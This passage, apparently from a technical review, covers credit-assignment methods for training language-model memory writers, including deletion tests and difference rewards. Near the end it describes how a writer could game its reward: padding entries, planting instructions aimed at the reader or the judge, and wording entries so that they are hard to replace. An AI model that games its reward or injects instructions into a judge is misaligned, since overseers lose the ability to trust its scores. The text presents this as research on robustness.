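*AttriMem* (2026) assigns credit at a much finer scale. It adds local rewards to the shared outcome reward, based on how much individual tokens contributed to the final answer. In the entry "The patient, who came in on Tuesday, is allergic to penicillin", it could reward the words about the allergy but not the day of the visit. The method outperformed other trained writers on questions about long dialogues, and the gains carried over to other benchmarks and readers. Jia and colleagues group it with MemBuilder as a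 method that relies on observed attribution and does not test what happens when an entry is missing.

### Credit for recovered evidence

In Fei and colleagues' Hy-Memory, the writer processes a conversation in chunks of about ten turns. Language models have already recorded which chunk introduced each fact. When a later answer contains a fact, the chunk that introduced it gets the credit, regardless of which entry the reader used.

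1. Eight runs start from copies of the same bank, and each processes up to five chunks.
2. A frozen reader answers questions using only what the retriever returns from each finished bank. Some questions test a single chunk, while others need facts from several.
3. For the questions that need several chunks, a judging model decides how fully the answer recovered the facts from each one.
4. The method compares each chunk's score with the scores for the same chunk in the other runs, and uses the resulting advantage for all the writes made in that chunk.

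The score for chunk $t$ is

$$s_t = P_t + 2\,O_t - 0.3\,G_t$$

where $P_t$ is the average result on questions about that chunk alone, $O_t$ is the average share of its evidence recovered in answers that need several chunks, and $G_t$ is a penalty for making the bank grow too much. Some of the questions in $P_t$ are traps about things that the writer shouldn't have stored, such as how the nurse travelled. The correct answer to a trap is that the bank has no such record.

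This method handles the door code example better than the earlier methods do. Suppose the agent hears "47" in chunk 2 and "19" in chunk 5, but the writer stores only the first half. When asked for the code, the reader replies that it starts with 47. Chunk 2 gets full credit for its part of the answer, and chunk 5 gets none. Leave-one-out and Shapley credit would both give the first half nothing if credit depended on opening the door, because half the code doesn't open it.

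However, the chunk that introduced a fact gets the credit even if the writer saved the fact only later. If the writer ignores the door code at first and stores it when the nurse repeats it, the earlier chunk can still score well. The reader may also guess a fact without help from memory. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that their attribution is based on evidence, not counterfactuals.

Comparing runs corrects part of this error. If the later answer contains the code whether or not the writer stored it at first, all the runs score the same and the early write gets no advantage. But the eight runs share a bank only at the first chunk, so later differences in score can also come from the bank each run inherited.

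Hy-Memory averaged 55.49% across four memory frameworks, compared with 54.62% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.66% for the model it started from. It effectively tied Claude on two of the frameworks, leading by 0.01 and 0.02 points, and led by 2.86 points on one not used in training. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from assigning credit to chunks, because the researchers did not compare their credit rule with a shared reward, and Hy-Memory also learned from a larger model before reinforcement learning.

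### Passing value back to earlier entries

None of these rules gives proper credit to the rash note from the earlier three-note example, which was useful only because it led to the penicillin note.

*Uni-Mem* traces credit through the history of updates to a memory, which worked better than assigning credit without that history. This helps when the writer rewrites an entry, but not with the rash note and the penicillin note, which are separate entries.

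Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, connect separate entries. Whenever an agent finishes a task, their system stores a new entry about it and records the entries that the agent had retrieved as the new entry's parents. Each entry also has a value, which estimates how useful it is to retrieve. After a task with reward $R$, the error in the value of a retrieved entry $m$ is

$$\delta_m = R + \gamma\,Q(m_{\text{new}}) - Q(m)$$

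where $Q$ is an entry's value, $m_{\text{new}}$ is the entry created from the task, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1. Including the new entry's value gives $m$ credit for leading to something useful. The system then passes the error back to the parents of $m$, their parents and so on, with a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^d$ for an ancestor $d$ steps back. The setting $\lambda$ controls how quickly this credit fades.

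Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.5$, the learning rate is 0.1 and all values start at zero. In session 3, the agent retrieves the penicillin note and earns a reward of 0.6 on the allergy task. The error is 0.6, so the penicillin note's value rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The rash note is one step back, so its value rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027, without anyone rerunning session 2.

But the parent records list only what the agent retrieved. If the retriever had also returned the bus remark in session 2, that remark would be another parent of the penicillin note and would gain the same 0.027. Rerunning session 2 without the remark would show that the agent still asked about the rash.

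MemQ uses these values to choose entries for a frozen model, but does not train a model to write them. Across five benchmarks of coding and agent tasks, it averaged 56.17% on held-out tasks. MemRL, a similar system that credits only the entries retrieved for the current task, averaged 53.18%, and the best competing method averaged 53.65%.

The ablations are harder to interpret, because removing two parts of the method lowered results less than removing one. Setting $\lambda$ to 0, which stops errors from passing back to earlier entries, lowered held-out results on three benchmarks by 8.57, 4.41 and 4.88 points. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 does the same and removes the new entry's value from the calculation, but it lowered those results by only 5.72, 2.43 and 3.73 points. Passing errors back seems to help when the calculation includes the new entry's value, but these results don't show that it would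 help on its own.

### Word overlap compared with removal

Anand, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOIR*, directly compare a cheap record of use with a counterfactual test. MEMOIR adjusts how readily the retriever returns each entry, according to whether the entry seemed to support earlier answers. Its cheap score for entry $m$ and answer $a$ is the share of the entry's words that also appear in the answer:

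$$\tau_m = \frac{|\text{words}(a) \cap \text{words}(m)|}{|\text{words}(m)|}$$

The counterfactual alternative removes each retrieved entry in turn and measures how much the answer changes.

If the reader answers the allergy question with "The patient is allergic to penicillin," entry 1 scores 1 because the answer contains all of its words. Entry 2 states the same fact but scores 0.33, because only "penicillin" and "patient" match. The bus remark scores 0.17 for the word "the". If the reader answers the door question with just "4719", both halves of the code score 0 because neither "47" nor "19" matches "4719" as a word, even though removing either half would change the answer. Anand and colleagues warn that word overlap can miss paraphrases, numbers and short pieces of evidence.

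Across 1,905 LoCoMo questions, the correlation with success was 0.447 for word overlap and 0.493 for the removal score. The difference of 0.046 was statistically significant (95% interval 0.011 to 0.081), but the removal score had a typical delay of 67.0 milliseconds, compared with 6.7 for word overlap.

"Success" here means that the retriever found the annotated evidence, not that the agent completed a task, so the case for word overlap is weaker than it looks. The researchers also averaged the scores over all the entries retrieved for a question before calculating the correlation. The test therefore shows whether a high average score indicates a good set of entries, but not whether either score credits the right entry within the set, which a writer would need. Even the better score explains only about a quarter of the variation in retrieval success.

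MEMOIR also shows how credit based on retrieval can reinforce itself. An entry can gain importance only when the retriever returns it, and higher importance makes the retriever more likely to return it again. Importance never falls, because the researchers found that lowering it over time buried facts that later questions needed. Without a correction for this feedback, importance scores raised the share of evidence found among the top five entries by 0.42 percentage points, which is not clearly different from zero. The gain was 1.13 points with a bonus for rarely retrieved entries, and 1.50 points when the system also ignored the reader's low-confidence answers.

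### When association changes the credit

Most of the scores that train or guide memory here aren't counterfactual for individual entries.

| Method | What gets the credit | Basis for the credit | Tests removal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Retrieved passage | Change in the answer's probability | Yes |
| Mem-T | Single write | Annotated evidence and retrieval | No |
| MemBuilder | Type of memory | Number of retrievals | No |
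| AttriMem | Stored content | Token contributions to the answer | No |
| Hy-Memory | Chunk of conversation | Evidence recovered in answers | No |
| MemQ | Entry and its ancestors | Outcomes after retrieval | No |
| MEMOIR, cheap score | Retrieved entry | Words shared with the answer | No |
| MEMOIR, costly score | Retrieved entry | Change in the answer | Yes |

A retrieval log, a citation and a deletion test would all credit both halves of the door code, so the difference doesn't always matter.

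The methods disagree about the allergy entries because citations and annotated evidence can credit both copies, while a deletion test credits neither. They also disagree when an irrelevant entry regularly appears alongside a useful one. Behnam shows that if the retriever always returns two entries together, a log of outcomes can at best determine their combined value. The log would look the same whether the useful entry was worth 0.4 and the other nothing, or each was worth 0.2. Behnam checked 55 configurations of 14 standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log determined the value of even one entry. One reason is that a benchmark may give each question its own set of entries and ask it only once, and a single outcome can determine at most one of those entries' values.

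Differences in task difficulty can reverse the ranking of memory entries. Suppose the retriever returns a note on drug interactions only for hard prescriptions, where the agent succeeds 50% of the time with the note and 20% without it. It returns a useless remark about a bus only in easy tasks, where the agent succeeds 95% of the time either way. The average reward after retrieval is 0.5 for the note and 0.95 for the remark, although their real effects are 0.3 and 0.

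*Spatial Memory Agent* (2026) scores its entries by this kind of average, and cautions that the score is not a causal measure of an entry's quality. One of MemQ's results is hard to interpret for the same reason. On a benchmark of workflow tasks, the value of the top-ranked entry before a task correlated with success at 0.640. The agent succeeded in 16.7% of tasks in the lowest range of values and 91.5% in one of the highest. An entry may have a high value because it is useful, but also because it is retrieved for tasks the agent would complete anyway.

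Testing what happens without an entry can correct these errors, but collecting more records of the same kind doesn't. Jia and colleagues raised their writer's accuracy on LoCoMo from 70.2% to 77.5% by adding deletion tests to retrieval and citation records.

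## A memory writer trained on deletion tests

The method behind that gain is Hindsight Memory-PRM, which Jia and colleagues published in August 2026. After each session, a reader takes an exam using the memory bank. When the reader cites an entry, the system can delete that entry and have the reader answer again. The memory writer earns the most credit when the deletion changes the answer from right to wrong.

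The writer is an 8-billion-parameter model that first learns to copy a larger model's choices. At each turn of a dialogue, it makes two decisions, one about dated events and one about lasting facts, such as where someone works. For each decision, it can write a new entry, merge the information into an existing one, or do nothing. A merge adds a new version to the entry and keeps the old ones.

The writer can't delete anything, and the system stores a word-for-word copy of every turn. The writer therefore learns how to organise information so that the retriever can find it, but never has to choose what to discard. The results may not carry over to agents with limited memory.

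### One training step

1. The system makes eight copies of the current bank. The writer works through the same session once with each copy, which takes about 22 turns and 37 decisions.
2. The reader takes the same exam with each of the eight banks, answering up to 24 questions. For each question, the system logs the entries that the retriever returned and those that the reader cited, and a judging model marks the answer.
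3. Many of the questions depend on a single turn of the dialogue. For these, the system deletes the entry that came from that turn and that the reader cited. The retriever then searches the smaller bank and the reader answers once more.
4. Each entry gets a credit, and every write or merge that contributed to the entry receives the same amount.
5. The system compares the eight runs and updates the writer. It picks one of the eight banks at random to carry over to the next session.

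The credit has five possible values, which the nurse's entries can illustrate:

| What happened in the exam | Credit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The retriever never returned the entry | 0 | The bus remark, when no question brings it up |
| The retriever returned it for a correct answer, but the reader didn't cite it | 0.3 | The second allergy entry |
| The reader cited it, and the answer stays correct without it | 0.6 | The first allergy entry |
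| The reader cited it, and the answer becomes wrong without it | 1.0 | The first half of the door code, when the question is how the code starts |
| The reader cited it in a wrong answer, and the answer becomes correct without it | −1.0 | An entry that misstates the code, when the bank also holds a correct copy |

An entry that helps with several questions gets the highest of its credits, not their sum. The −1.0 counts separately, so success on other questions can't hide it.

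Plain leave-one-out credit would give both allergy entries zero. Here they get 0.6 and 0.3, so the writer is still rewarded for recording the allergy. However, the bus remark would also get 0.3 if the retriever happened to return it alongside a correct answer.

Deletion tests can't reveal a fact that the writer never stored, so the writer also gets a penalty when it does nothing at a turn and the reader later fails a question about that turn. Removing this penalty lowered accuracy on LoCoMo by 9.3 points, slightly more than the 8.1 points lost by removing the credit for entries.

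Doing nothing is also usually the right choice. It accounts for about 30 of the 37 decisions, but it produces no entry to test. To cover these decisions, Jia and colleagues train a second, smaller model, the critic, which uses the information available to the writer at the time to predict how useful each decision will be. The critic learns from retrieval, citation and deletion records of the larger model's runs.

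The researchers tested the critic by deleting the 10% of entries it scored highest, which lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Deleting a random 10% lowered it by 2.1 points, and deleting the lowest-scored 10% lowered it by 0.8. An earlier version of the critic ranked entries in much the same order as its training labels but failed this test, because deleting its highest-scored entries lowered accuracy less than deleting random ones.

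The reward for decision $t$ combines all of these parts:

$$r_t = 5R \cdot \mathbf{1}[t = T] + 3u_t - 1.5\,\text{miss}_t + \lambda\,s_t$$

$R$ is the share of exam questions answered correctly, which the system adds to the reward only at the last decision, $T$. The credit is $u_t$, the penalty for an omission is $\text{miss}_t$, and the critic's score is $s_t$. The weight $\lambda$ falls from 1.2 to 0.2 during training. In the last third of training, the exam score made up 62% of the reward by size, the entry credit 34%, and the critic's score and the penalty about 2% each. The method therefore supplements a shared score with entry credit rather than replacing it.

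### Entries that need no test

The system reads from the bank during the exam, when it searches for entries to merge into, and when it adds entries from the same turn as a retrieved one. About three quarters of the entries on LoCoMo appear in none of these reads. Deleting one of them leaves every prompt unchanged, so the answers can change only through randomness in the model. The system can therefore give these entries zero credit without running anything.

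Jia and colleagues checked this on one development dialogue:

| Entries deleted | Share of the bank | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved | 74.6% | −0.1 points |
| Retrieved but never cited | 18.2% | −1.9 points |
| Cited | 7.2% | −12.4 points |

In 500 comparisons, the prompts with and without an unread entry were identical, so the −0.1 comes from variation in the judging model.

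Entries with these zeros are safer to delete than duplicates that get zero leave-one-out credit, because deleting all of the unread entries at once doesn't affect the exam. A different exam might still require some of them.

### Questions that one deletion can settle

Ordinary benchmark questions are a poor way to test the remaining entries. When Jia and colleagues removed the turn containing the evidence for a LoCoMo question, the reader's accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 94.8%. When the reader still answered correctly, it was usually because the same information was available elsewhere.

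An effect that small is hard to tell from noise. If the judge's error rate is $\varepsilon$ and the true effect is $\delta$, the number of repeats needed is about

$$n \ge \frac{(1.645 + 1.645)^2\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

The two values of 1.645 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing a real effect. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.039$, testing one entry would take $n \approx 340$ repeats, and each session produces many entries.

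The researchers instead had a language model write questions about particular turns, and kept a question only if it passed three checks with the same reader that takes the exam:

- With no dialogue at all, the reader fails, so it can't answer from general knowledge.
- With only the chosen turn, the reader succeeds, so the turn contains the answer.
- With everything except that turn, the reader fails, so the information isn't available elsewhere.

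Between 51% and 59% of the questions passed. On a retest, removing the chosen turn made 98.7% of the answers wrong, compared with 71.5% for questions that had passed only one check. A model from a different family agreed with the checks on 93.5% of 200 sampled questions.

The 98.7% figure applies to removing a turn from the dialogue. During training, the system instead deletes a memory entry, which changed the answer in only 68% of tests. In most of the other cases, the memory bank held the same fact in another entry. The retriever replaces the deleted entry with the next-best one, so each test compares an entry with its substitute.

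The checks also exclude the two situations that make leave-one-out credit misleading. A question about an allergy fails the last check if the allergy comes up in two different turns, and a question about the full door code fails the second check if each half comes from a different turn. So deletion works well here partly because the researchers chose questions it applies to. An entry that is useful only together with another can be tested clearly only if someone writes a question about its part of the answer.

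### How much the deletion tests added

The main comparison keeps the writer, the storage system and the reader the same and changes only the training signal.

| Training signal | LoCoMo (975 questions) | LongMemEval (400 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond copying the larger model | 62.5% | 64.0% |
| Exam score only | 63.4% | 66.0% |
| With critic, omission penalty, and credit for retrieval and citation | 70.2% | 72.5% |
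| With deletion tests as well | 77.5% | 79.0% |

Credit for retrieval and citation seems to account for less than a point of the rise from 63.4% to 70.2%. The full method also includes the critic and the penalty for omissions, and when the researchers removed the entry credit but kept the critic, accuracy was 69.4%.

The last step, of 7.3 points, measures the effect of running deletion tests during training. It may understate the value of deletion in general, because the critic in the 70.2% version had already learned from deletion records.

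Jia and colleagues ran two controls to test whether larger or more varied rewards explained the gain. The first shuffled the labels, assigning the same number of 1.0 credits at random among the cited entries. Accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as with no deletion tests. The second rescaled the retrieval and citation credit to match the size and spread of the full credit, and accuracy was 70.6%. The gain therefore depends on giving the 1.0 credits to the right entries.

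A gain from deletion tests fits Behnam's finding that deliberately removing an entry can show its value, which often can't be determined from retrieval logs. Most of the benefit came from identifying necessary entries, since using only the 1.0 credit gave 75.9%, compared with 71.8% for only the −1.0 credit.

The 975 LoCoMo questions come from only five dialogues, and questions about the same dialogue share a memory bank and its mistakes, so the result is less certain than it would be with 975 independent questions. The full method beat the version without deletion tests in all five dialogues, by 6.8 to 7.7 points, but a one-sided sign test on five dialogues cannot give a $p$-value below 1/32, or about 0.03. LongMemEval has 400 separate test cases and shows a similar gap of 6.5 points, which is better evidence that the effect is real.

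One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the exam questions, answered them and marked the answers. When the researchers repeated the LoCoMo test with a different model as reader and judge, the full method scored 74.8% and the version trained on exam scores alone scored 61.2%. This suggests that at least some of what the writer learned carries over to a different reader.

Some of what the memory writer learned was specific to its training benchmark. The writer trained on LoCoMo scored only 58.4% on LongMemEval, where many questions are about facts that change or things the assistant said. Rewriting the storage rules to cover these raised the score to 71.2% without further training.

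The deletion tests roughly double the computation for each exam, but the writer needed only about 120 runs to beat the best result of training on exam scores alone, which took 9,600. Including preparation, the full training used about 0.55 million calls to the reader and other helper models, compared with 1.34 million for training on exam scores alone.

### Checking the credit by undoing writes

The credit is based on the presence counterfactual. To test how closely this tracks the action counterfactual, Jia and colleagues replaced each of 300 operations (180 writes and 120 merges) with "do nothing", let the writer continue from there, and compared the final exam scores.

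The rank correlation between credit and the effect of undoing the operation was 0.72 (95% interval 0.66 to 0.77). It was 0.78 for writes and 0.61 for merges. Using the measured effects in place of the credit would have reversed the training signal for 8.7% of the operations, mostly merges.

Two kinds of error stood out. Early writes got too much credit when a later merge would have made up for their absence (12%), like the nurse's door note. Preparatory writes got too little credit when they were useful mainly because later merges could attach to them (7%), like the rash note.

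The correlation is much higher than the 0.16 that Yan and colleagues found for HiMPO, but the two tests are very different. HiMPO's agent ran new searches after each change, which adds noise, whereas a LoCoMo dialogue stays the same whatever the writer does. Also, most of the writer's decisions are to do nothing, and the 300 operations include none of these.

The credit that Jia and colleagues assign to an entry can show that removing it turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, for this particular reader. They state that it does not estimate the true difference the entry makes. The values 0.3 and 0.6 only rank entries, and the spacing between them has little effect on accuracy, which was between 77.1% and 77.6% with three other sets of weights.

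### What the writer learned to do

During training on LoCoMo, merges rose from 3.0% to 14.5% of the writer's actions, while new writes fell by about half. The finished banks had 198 entries, down from 412. Each entry had an average of 6.1 versions, compared with 1.4 for the larger model that the writer first copied.

Merging helps the retriever because the system matches a question against each version of an entry separately but returns all the versions together. Each of the ten places can therefore hold several related facts for the reader. Part of the writer's advantage comes from fitting more text into those places. When the system returned only the matching version and kept the amount of text fixed, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 75.6%.

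The credit rule also favours merging. Every operation that contributed to an entry gets the entry's full credit, so if the writer builds an entry with one write and three merges and it earns 1.0, the four operations receive 4.0 in total. A writer could exploit this by attaching weak facts to a valuable entry. Jia and colleagues therefore trained writers under three other rules:

| How operations share an entry's credit | Accuracy | Versions per entry |
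|---|---|---|
| Each gets the full credit | 77.5% | 6.1 |
| They split it equally | 77.0% | 5.4 |
| Only those behind a cited version get it | 76.6% | 5.2 |
| Only the last contributor gets it | 75.4% | 3.9 |

Splitting the credit removes most of the incentive to pad entries but barely changes the results, so extra credit isn't the main reason the writer merges entries. The researchers kept the original rule because training took about 40% more steps to settle with splitting, but they recommend splitting where the extra training is practical.

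A fixed rule that merged similar facts reached 5.7 versions per entry but only 66.5% accuracy, so merging a lot isn't enough by itself. The trained writer was evidently better at choosing which facts belong together.

The researchers also tried five ways of gaming the exam. They copied exam questions into entries, planted instructions to cite an entry, wrote entries as ready-made answers, made entries very long, and added instructions aimed at the judge. All five scored between 3.1 and 9.4 points below the unmanipulated version. The judge is given only the question, the correct answer and the reader's answer, so instructions hidden in the bank never reach it. But the researchers designed these tricks themselves, and a writer trained for longer could find others.

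### Related experiments

No independent replication had appeared by December 2026, but an experiment by Tang and colleagues comes close to the main comparison. They trained their writer with and without subtracting what the old memory would have scored. Only the writer trained with the subtraction consistently beat having no memory. With that writer's notes, the reader's F1 score rose from 40.0 to 51.3 for identifying entities and from 18.0 to 26.5 for identifying relations between them.

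The subtraction is meant only to reduce noise, whereas Jia and colleagues' credit is an additional reward and can change what the writer optimizes for. Both results indicate that a writer learns more from comparing outcomes with and without the stored information than from a score alone. However, Tang and colleagues study a single running memory and report variation only across repeated evaluations.

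*Uni-Mem* reaches high accuracy without deletion tests. For each question, it gathers the entries that came from the relevant parts of the dialogue, gives only those to a frozen model, and credits the writer if the model can answer. This tests whether the entries are enough for an answer, rather than whether each one is necessary, as deletion does. Both halves of the door code would get credit, because the model would see them together. The system scored 88.8% on LoCoMo, but this isn't comparable with 77.5% because it used different test dialogues, a different judge and a trained retriever.

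*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested a related question by erasing a trained agent's saved notes just after its context was first replaced. Later success fell by an average of 14.1 points. Replacing the notes with ones from another task lowered it by 11.5 points. The results confirm that the contents of the notes mattered, but they measure the effect of the whole memory, not of individual entries.

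*CoReMem* (2026) trains the model that uses the memory, and credits the steps that acted on it. This credit reduced the extra steps caused by a misplaced memory on a coding task from 2.1 to 0.3, and raised the benefit of memory from 1.7 to 2.3 points.

### How far ahead the reward looks

In Jia and colleagues' training, the later task is an exam at the end of the same session. The reader receives only what the retriever returns from the bank, so the exam resembles a short new session that begins immediately.

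An operation's training signal isn't limited to its own credit. It is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from that decision to the end of the session:

$$G_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s$$

The system then subtracts the average return at the same point in the session across the eight runs. Suppose one write earns a credit of 0.3, a later write earns 1.0, and the reader scores 0.8 in the exam. Ignoring the critic and any penalties, the return is 3 × 0.3 + 3 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.9 for the earlier write and 3 × 1.0 + 5 × 0.8 = 7.0 for the later one. The earlier write's return includes the later write's credit, so the writer can also gain from setting up its own later operations.

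The sum stops at the end of the session. Exams can include questions about earlier sessions, because the benchmark's own training questions are added to the exam once their evidence has appeared. But the system updates the writer after each exam, so a write in session 1 gets no credit from the exam after session 5, even if its entry determines an answer there. If the writer merges a new fact into that entry during session 5, the merge gets the credit instead.

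## Why credit for a single entry still rewards effects on later sessions

Jia and colleagues chose to add up rewards only until the end of each session, but deletion tests don't require that limit. If the exam came ten sessions later, the same tests would train the writer to affect that exam.

The argument has four steps:

1. Training updates the writer with credit that comes from a later session.
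2. Leave-one-out credit is the later score minus the score without the entry.
3. The score without the entry doesn't depend on what the entry says.
4. On average, therefore, training changes the writer's choice of text in the same way as if it had received the whole later score.

If all four hold, the subtraction makes the training signal less noisy but leaves the reward horizon where it was.

The first two steps describe existing methods. The third is an assumption that sometimes fails. The fourth has a published proof for teams of agents. Applying it to leave-one-out credit for memory entries is an inference from that proof, as are the calculations below that use the nurse's notes.

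### Why the subtracted score cancels out

Suppose the writer can word an entry in two ways. Later tasks succeed 80% of the time with wording A, 50% with wording B and 40% with no entry. Leave-one-out credit subtracts the 40% from each success rate, which gives 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B. A leads by 0.3 in credit, the same as its lead in success rate.

Writing nothing scores 0.4 and gets a credit of 0, so it trails A by 0.4 in both score and credit. The credit therefore also gives the right signal about whether to write at all.

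The general result follows from the policy-gradient formula, which underlies most reinforcement learning for language models. Let $h$ be everything the writer had read when it wrote the entry, and let $\pi(e \mid h)$ be its probability of choosing the text $e$. If the writer receives the whole later score, the average update is

$$g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\big[F(B_T)\,\nabla \log \pi(e \mid h)\big]$$

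Here $\nabla \log \pi(e \mid h)$ is the change to the model's weights that would make $e$ more likely, and the score determines how strongly to apply it. With leave-one-out credit, the average update is

$$g_{\text{credit}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\big(F(B_T) - F(B_T \setminus \{e\})\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(e \mid h)\big]$$

By step 3, the average score without the entry is some number $b(h)$ that is the same for every text. The two updates then differ by

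$$b(h)\sum_e \pi(e \mid h)\,\nabla \log \pi(e \mid h) = b(h)\,\nabla \sum_e \pi(e \mid h) = b(h)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all possible texts always add up to 1, so pushing every text up by the same amount has no net effect.

To see how the subtraction affects the noise, suppose the writer picks A or B with equal probability, and a single parameter, the log-odds of A, controls the choice. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Each later task either succeeds or fails.

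| Training signal | Average update | Variance of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | 0.075 | 0.157 |
| Later outcome minus an independent run without the entry | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| Later outcome minus a matched run without the entry | 0.075 | 0.057 |
| Later outcome minus the average for the two wordings, 0.65 | 0.075 | 0.051 |

In a matched run, the attempts with and without the entry use the same randomness, so any task that succeeds without the entry also succeeds with it. Matching removes much more noise than an independent run does, but subtracting the average score does slightly better than matching and doesn't require deleting the entry. Deletion becomes more useful when the bank holds many entries, because it also removes the effects of the other entries, which vary from run to run.

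This holds no matter when the later tasks happen. If $F$ adds up the scores from ten later sessions, the credit is the sum of ten differences, and A keeps its exact lead over B in each difference. An entry recording that the user never checks the test results would earn credit the same way if it helped the agent score higher in any of those sessions.

The writer still has as much incentive to help later sessions as it had under the full score. Crediting a single entry removes most of the later score from the writer's reward, but its choice of text couldn't change the part removed, which only added noise.

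### Difference rewards and counterfactual baselines

The idea of subtracting an outcome that one's own choice can't affect comes from research on teams of learning agents. When every agent receives the team's score, it is hard for each one to distinguish its own effect from everyone else's. *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) compares this to paying employees in stock options. Options give every employee a stake in the company's success, but in a large company an employee can hardly tell how their own work affects the share price.

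Their solution is a difference reward, which is the team's score minus a term that doesn't depend on the agent's own action. With any such reward, a change in an agent's action that raises its own reward also raises the team's score. One version subtracts the score the team would have had if the agent had taken a fixed action instead. When the fixed action is to do nothing, this corresponds to leave-one-out credit. Wolpert and Tumer named the fixed-action version the Wonderful Life Utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him.

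*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) describes a simulation of 168 agents that each choose one night a week to visit a bar, which is most enjoyable when neither empty nor crowded. Agents trained on the group's total enjoyment and agents trained on the difference reward both reached the best possible result, but those trained on the total took more than 30 times as long when all seven nights counted and five times as long when only one did. Dividing each night's enjoyment equally among the agents who came made the group's results worse over time, because an agent could increase its own reward while lowering the total.

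Replacing an action with "nothing" usually isn't the best choice. Wolpert and Tumer found that noise was lower when the replacement was close to the agent's average action, as in the last row of the table above. Ideally, the agent's reward is the actual score minus the average score over all the actions it might have taken. But this average depends on how likely the agent is to take each action, and those probabilities change as the agent learns from the reward.

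Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, showed that this circularity does no harm in policy-gradient training. Their method, COMA, trains a critic to predict the team's score for any combination of actions. To credit one agent, COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed and subtracts a counterfactual baseline from the predicted score. The baseline is the average predicted score over that agent's possible actions. The cancellation above is their proof with a memory entry in place of an agent's action.

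"Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients" tests COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where each agent controls one unit. COMA's win rate was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than that of a version whose baseline was a separate estimate of the overall situation's value. In principle, neither baseline changes the average update, so the gain presumably comes from better estimates and less noise.

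The choice of alternative matters less for training than for measuring an entry's value, because the alternative doesn't affect the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the text the writer chose.

### When later writes depend on the entry

When the members of a team act at the same moment, one agent's action can't change what the others do. But a memory writer acts many times in a row and reads its own earlier entries. Step 3 can then fail, because deleting an entry at the end doesn't remove the later entries it led the writer to add.

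Write $b(h, e)$ for the average score without the entry after the writer has chosen text $e$. It now varies with the text, so it no longer cancels:

$$g_{\text{credit}} = g_{\text{full}} - \mathbb{E}\big[b(h, e)\,\nabla \log \pi(e \mid h)\big]$$

Leave-one-out credit omits the last term from the update. This term favours texts that lead to a good memory bank, even if the entry itself later disappears.

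The same term explains the gap between the presence and action counterfactuals. If $b(h, \varnothing)$ is the average score when the writer writes nothing, then on average

$$C_{\text{action}} = C_{\text{presence}} + \big[b(h, e) - b(h, \varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the entry's value as preparation for later writes. For the three notes from the earlier example, it accounts for the whole difference:

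| Note | Action credit | Presence credit | Value as preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Penicillin | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The missing term can be large enough to reverse the training signal. Suppose wording A is "Rash after a medicine. Ask which one," and wording B leaves out the second sentence. Later success is again 0.8 with A and 0.5 with B. But A usually leads the agent to ask, and the writer then stores the answer in a new entry, so the score is still 0.75 if A is deleted at the end. If B is deleted, the score is 0.4. The credits are therefore 0.05 for A and 0.10 for B, so training favours B even though A leads to more later success.

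Leave-one-out credit can also reward a writer for making its entries hard to replace. Suppose the writer would normally store the door code again when the nurse repeats it in a later session. The first entry then gets no credit, because the agent could use the second one without it. If the first entry reads "Code 4719, already saved, do not store again," the writer skips the repeat and the first entry gets 0.4. The agent opens the door equally often in both cases, so a shared score wouldn't favour this wording.

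Jia and colleagues replayed a sample of operations and found that these two kinds of error affected roughly a fifth of them. The researchers rely on comparing runs that start from the same bank to correct the direction of training, but they note that nobody has formally established how well this works.

Wolpert and colleagues had already addressed this problem for teams that act over time. They define an agent's effect set as everything later that its starting state can change. They prove that a difference reward stays aligned with the team's score if it resets the whole effect set to fixed values, rather than only the agent's first action. The resulting state doesn't have to be possible, so the reward can be computed without rerunning anything.

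For a memory entry, this means deleting the entry together with every later entry that might depend on it. Deleting the rash note and the penicillin note together gives the rash note its full 0.6. Since the writer reads the bank before most writes, though, almost any later entry might depend on an earlier one. The safe choice is to delete everything from that write onward, which leaves the bank as it was just before the write:

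$$C_{\text{safe}}(t) = F(B_T) - F(B_{t-1})$$

The subtracted bank existed before the writer chose its text, so step 3 holds exactly as long as the scoring tasks don't depend on the text either. Tang and colleagues subtract much the same thing when they score later text with the frozen old memory. But the credit again includes the effects of all later writes, so it is noisier than credit measured by deleting one entry.

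That noise can matter more than the bias. Wolpert and Lawson, in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, note that in a system that changes over time, removing an early action normally means rerunning the system from the start, which can take a lot of computation. In their simulations of 50 agents, some rewards that broke the condition but had less noise consistently did better than rewards that met it. Leave-one-out credit for memory may likewise reduce noise enough to justify its bias, as long as most entries have little influence on later writes.

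### Three ways to add up credits

A training method also has to decide which credits go to which write. This can matter as much as how it calculates each credit.

The simplest method gives each write only the credit for its own entry. The average update is then the one above, with the term missing. The rash note gets no credit, and the writer has no incentive to prepare for later writes.

Another way is to give one action the sum of the credits for all the entries it created. This happens when a writer produces several entries in a single tool call, or when a method treats a whole session as one action. For an action that writes entries $e_1$ to $e_n$, the signal is

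$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(B_T) - F(B_T \setminus \{e_i\})\big] = n\,F(B_T) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} F(B_T \setminus \{e_i\})$$

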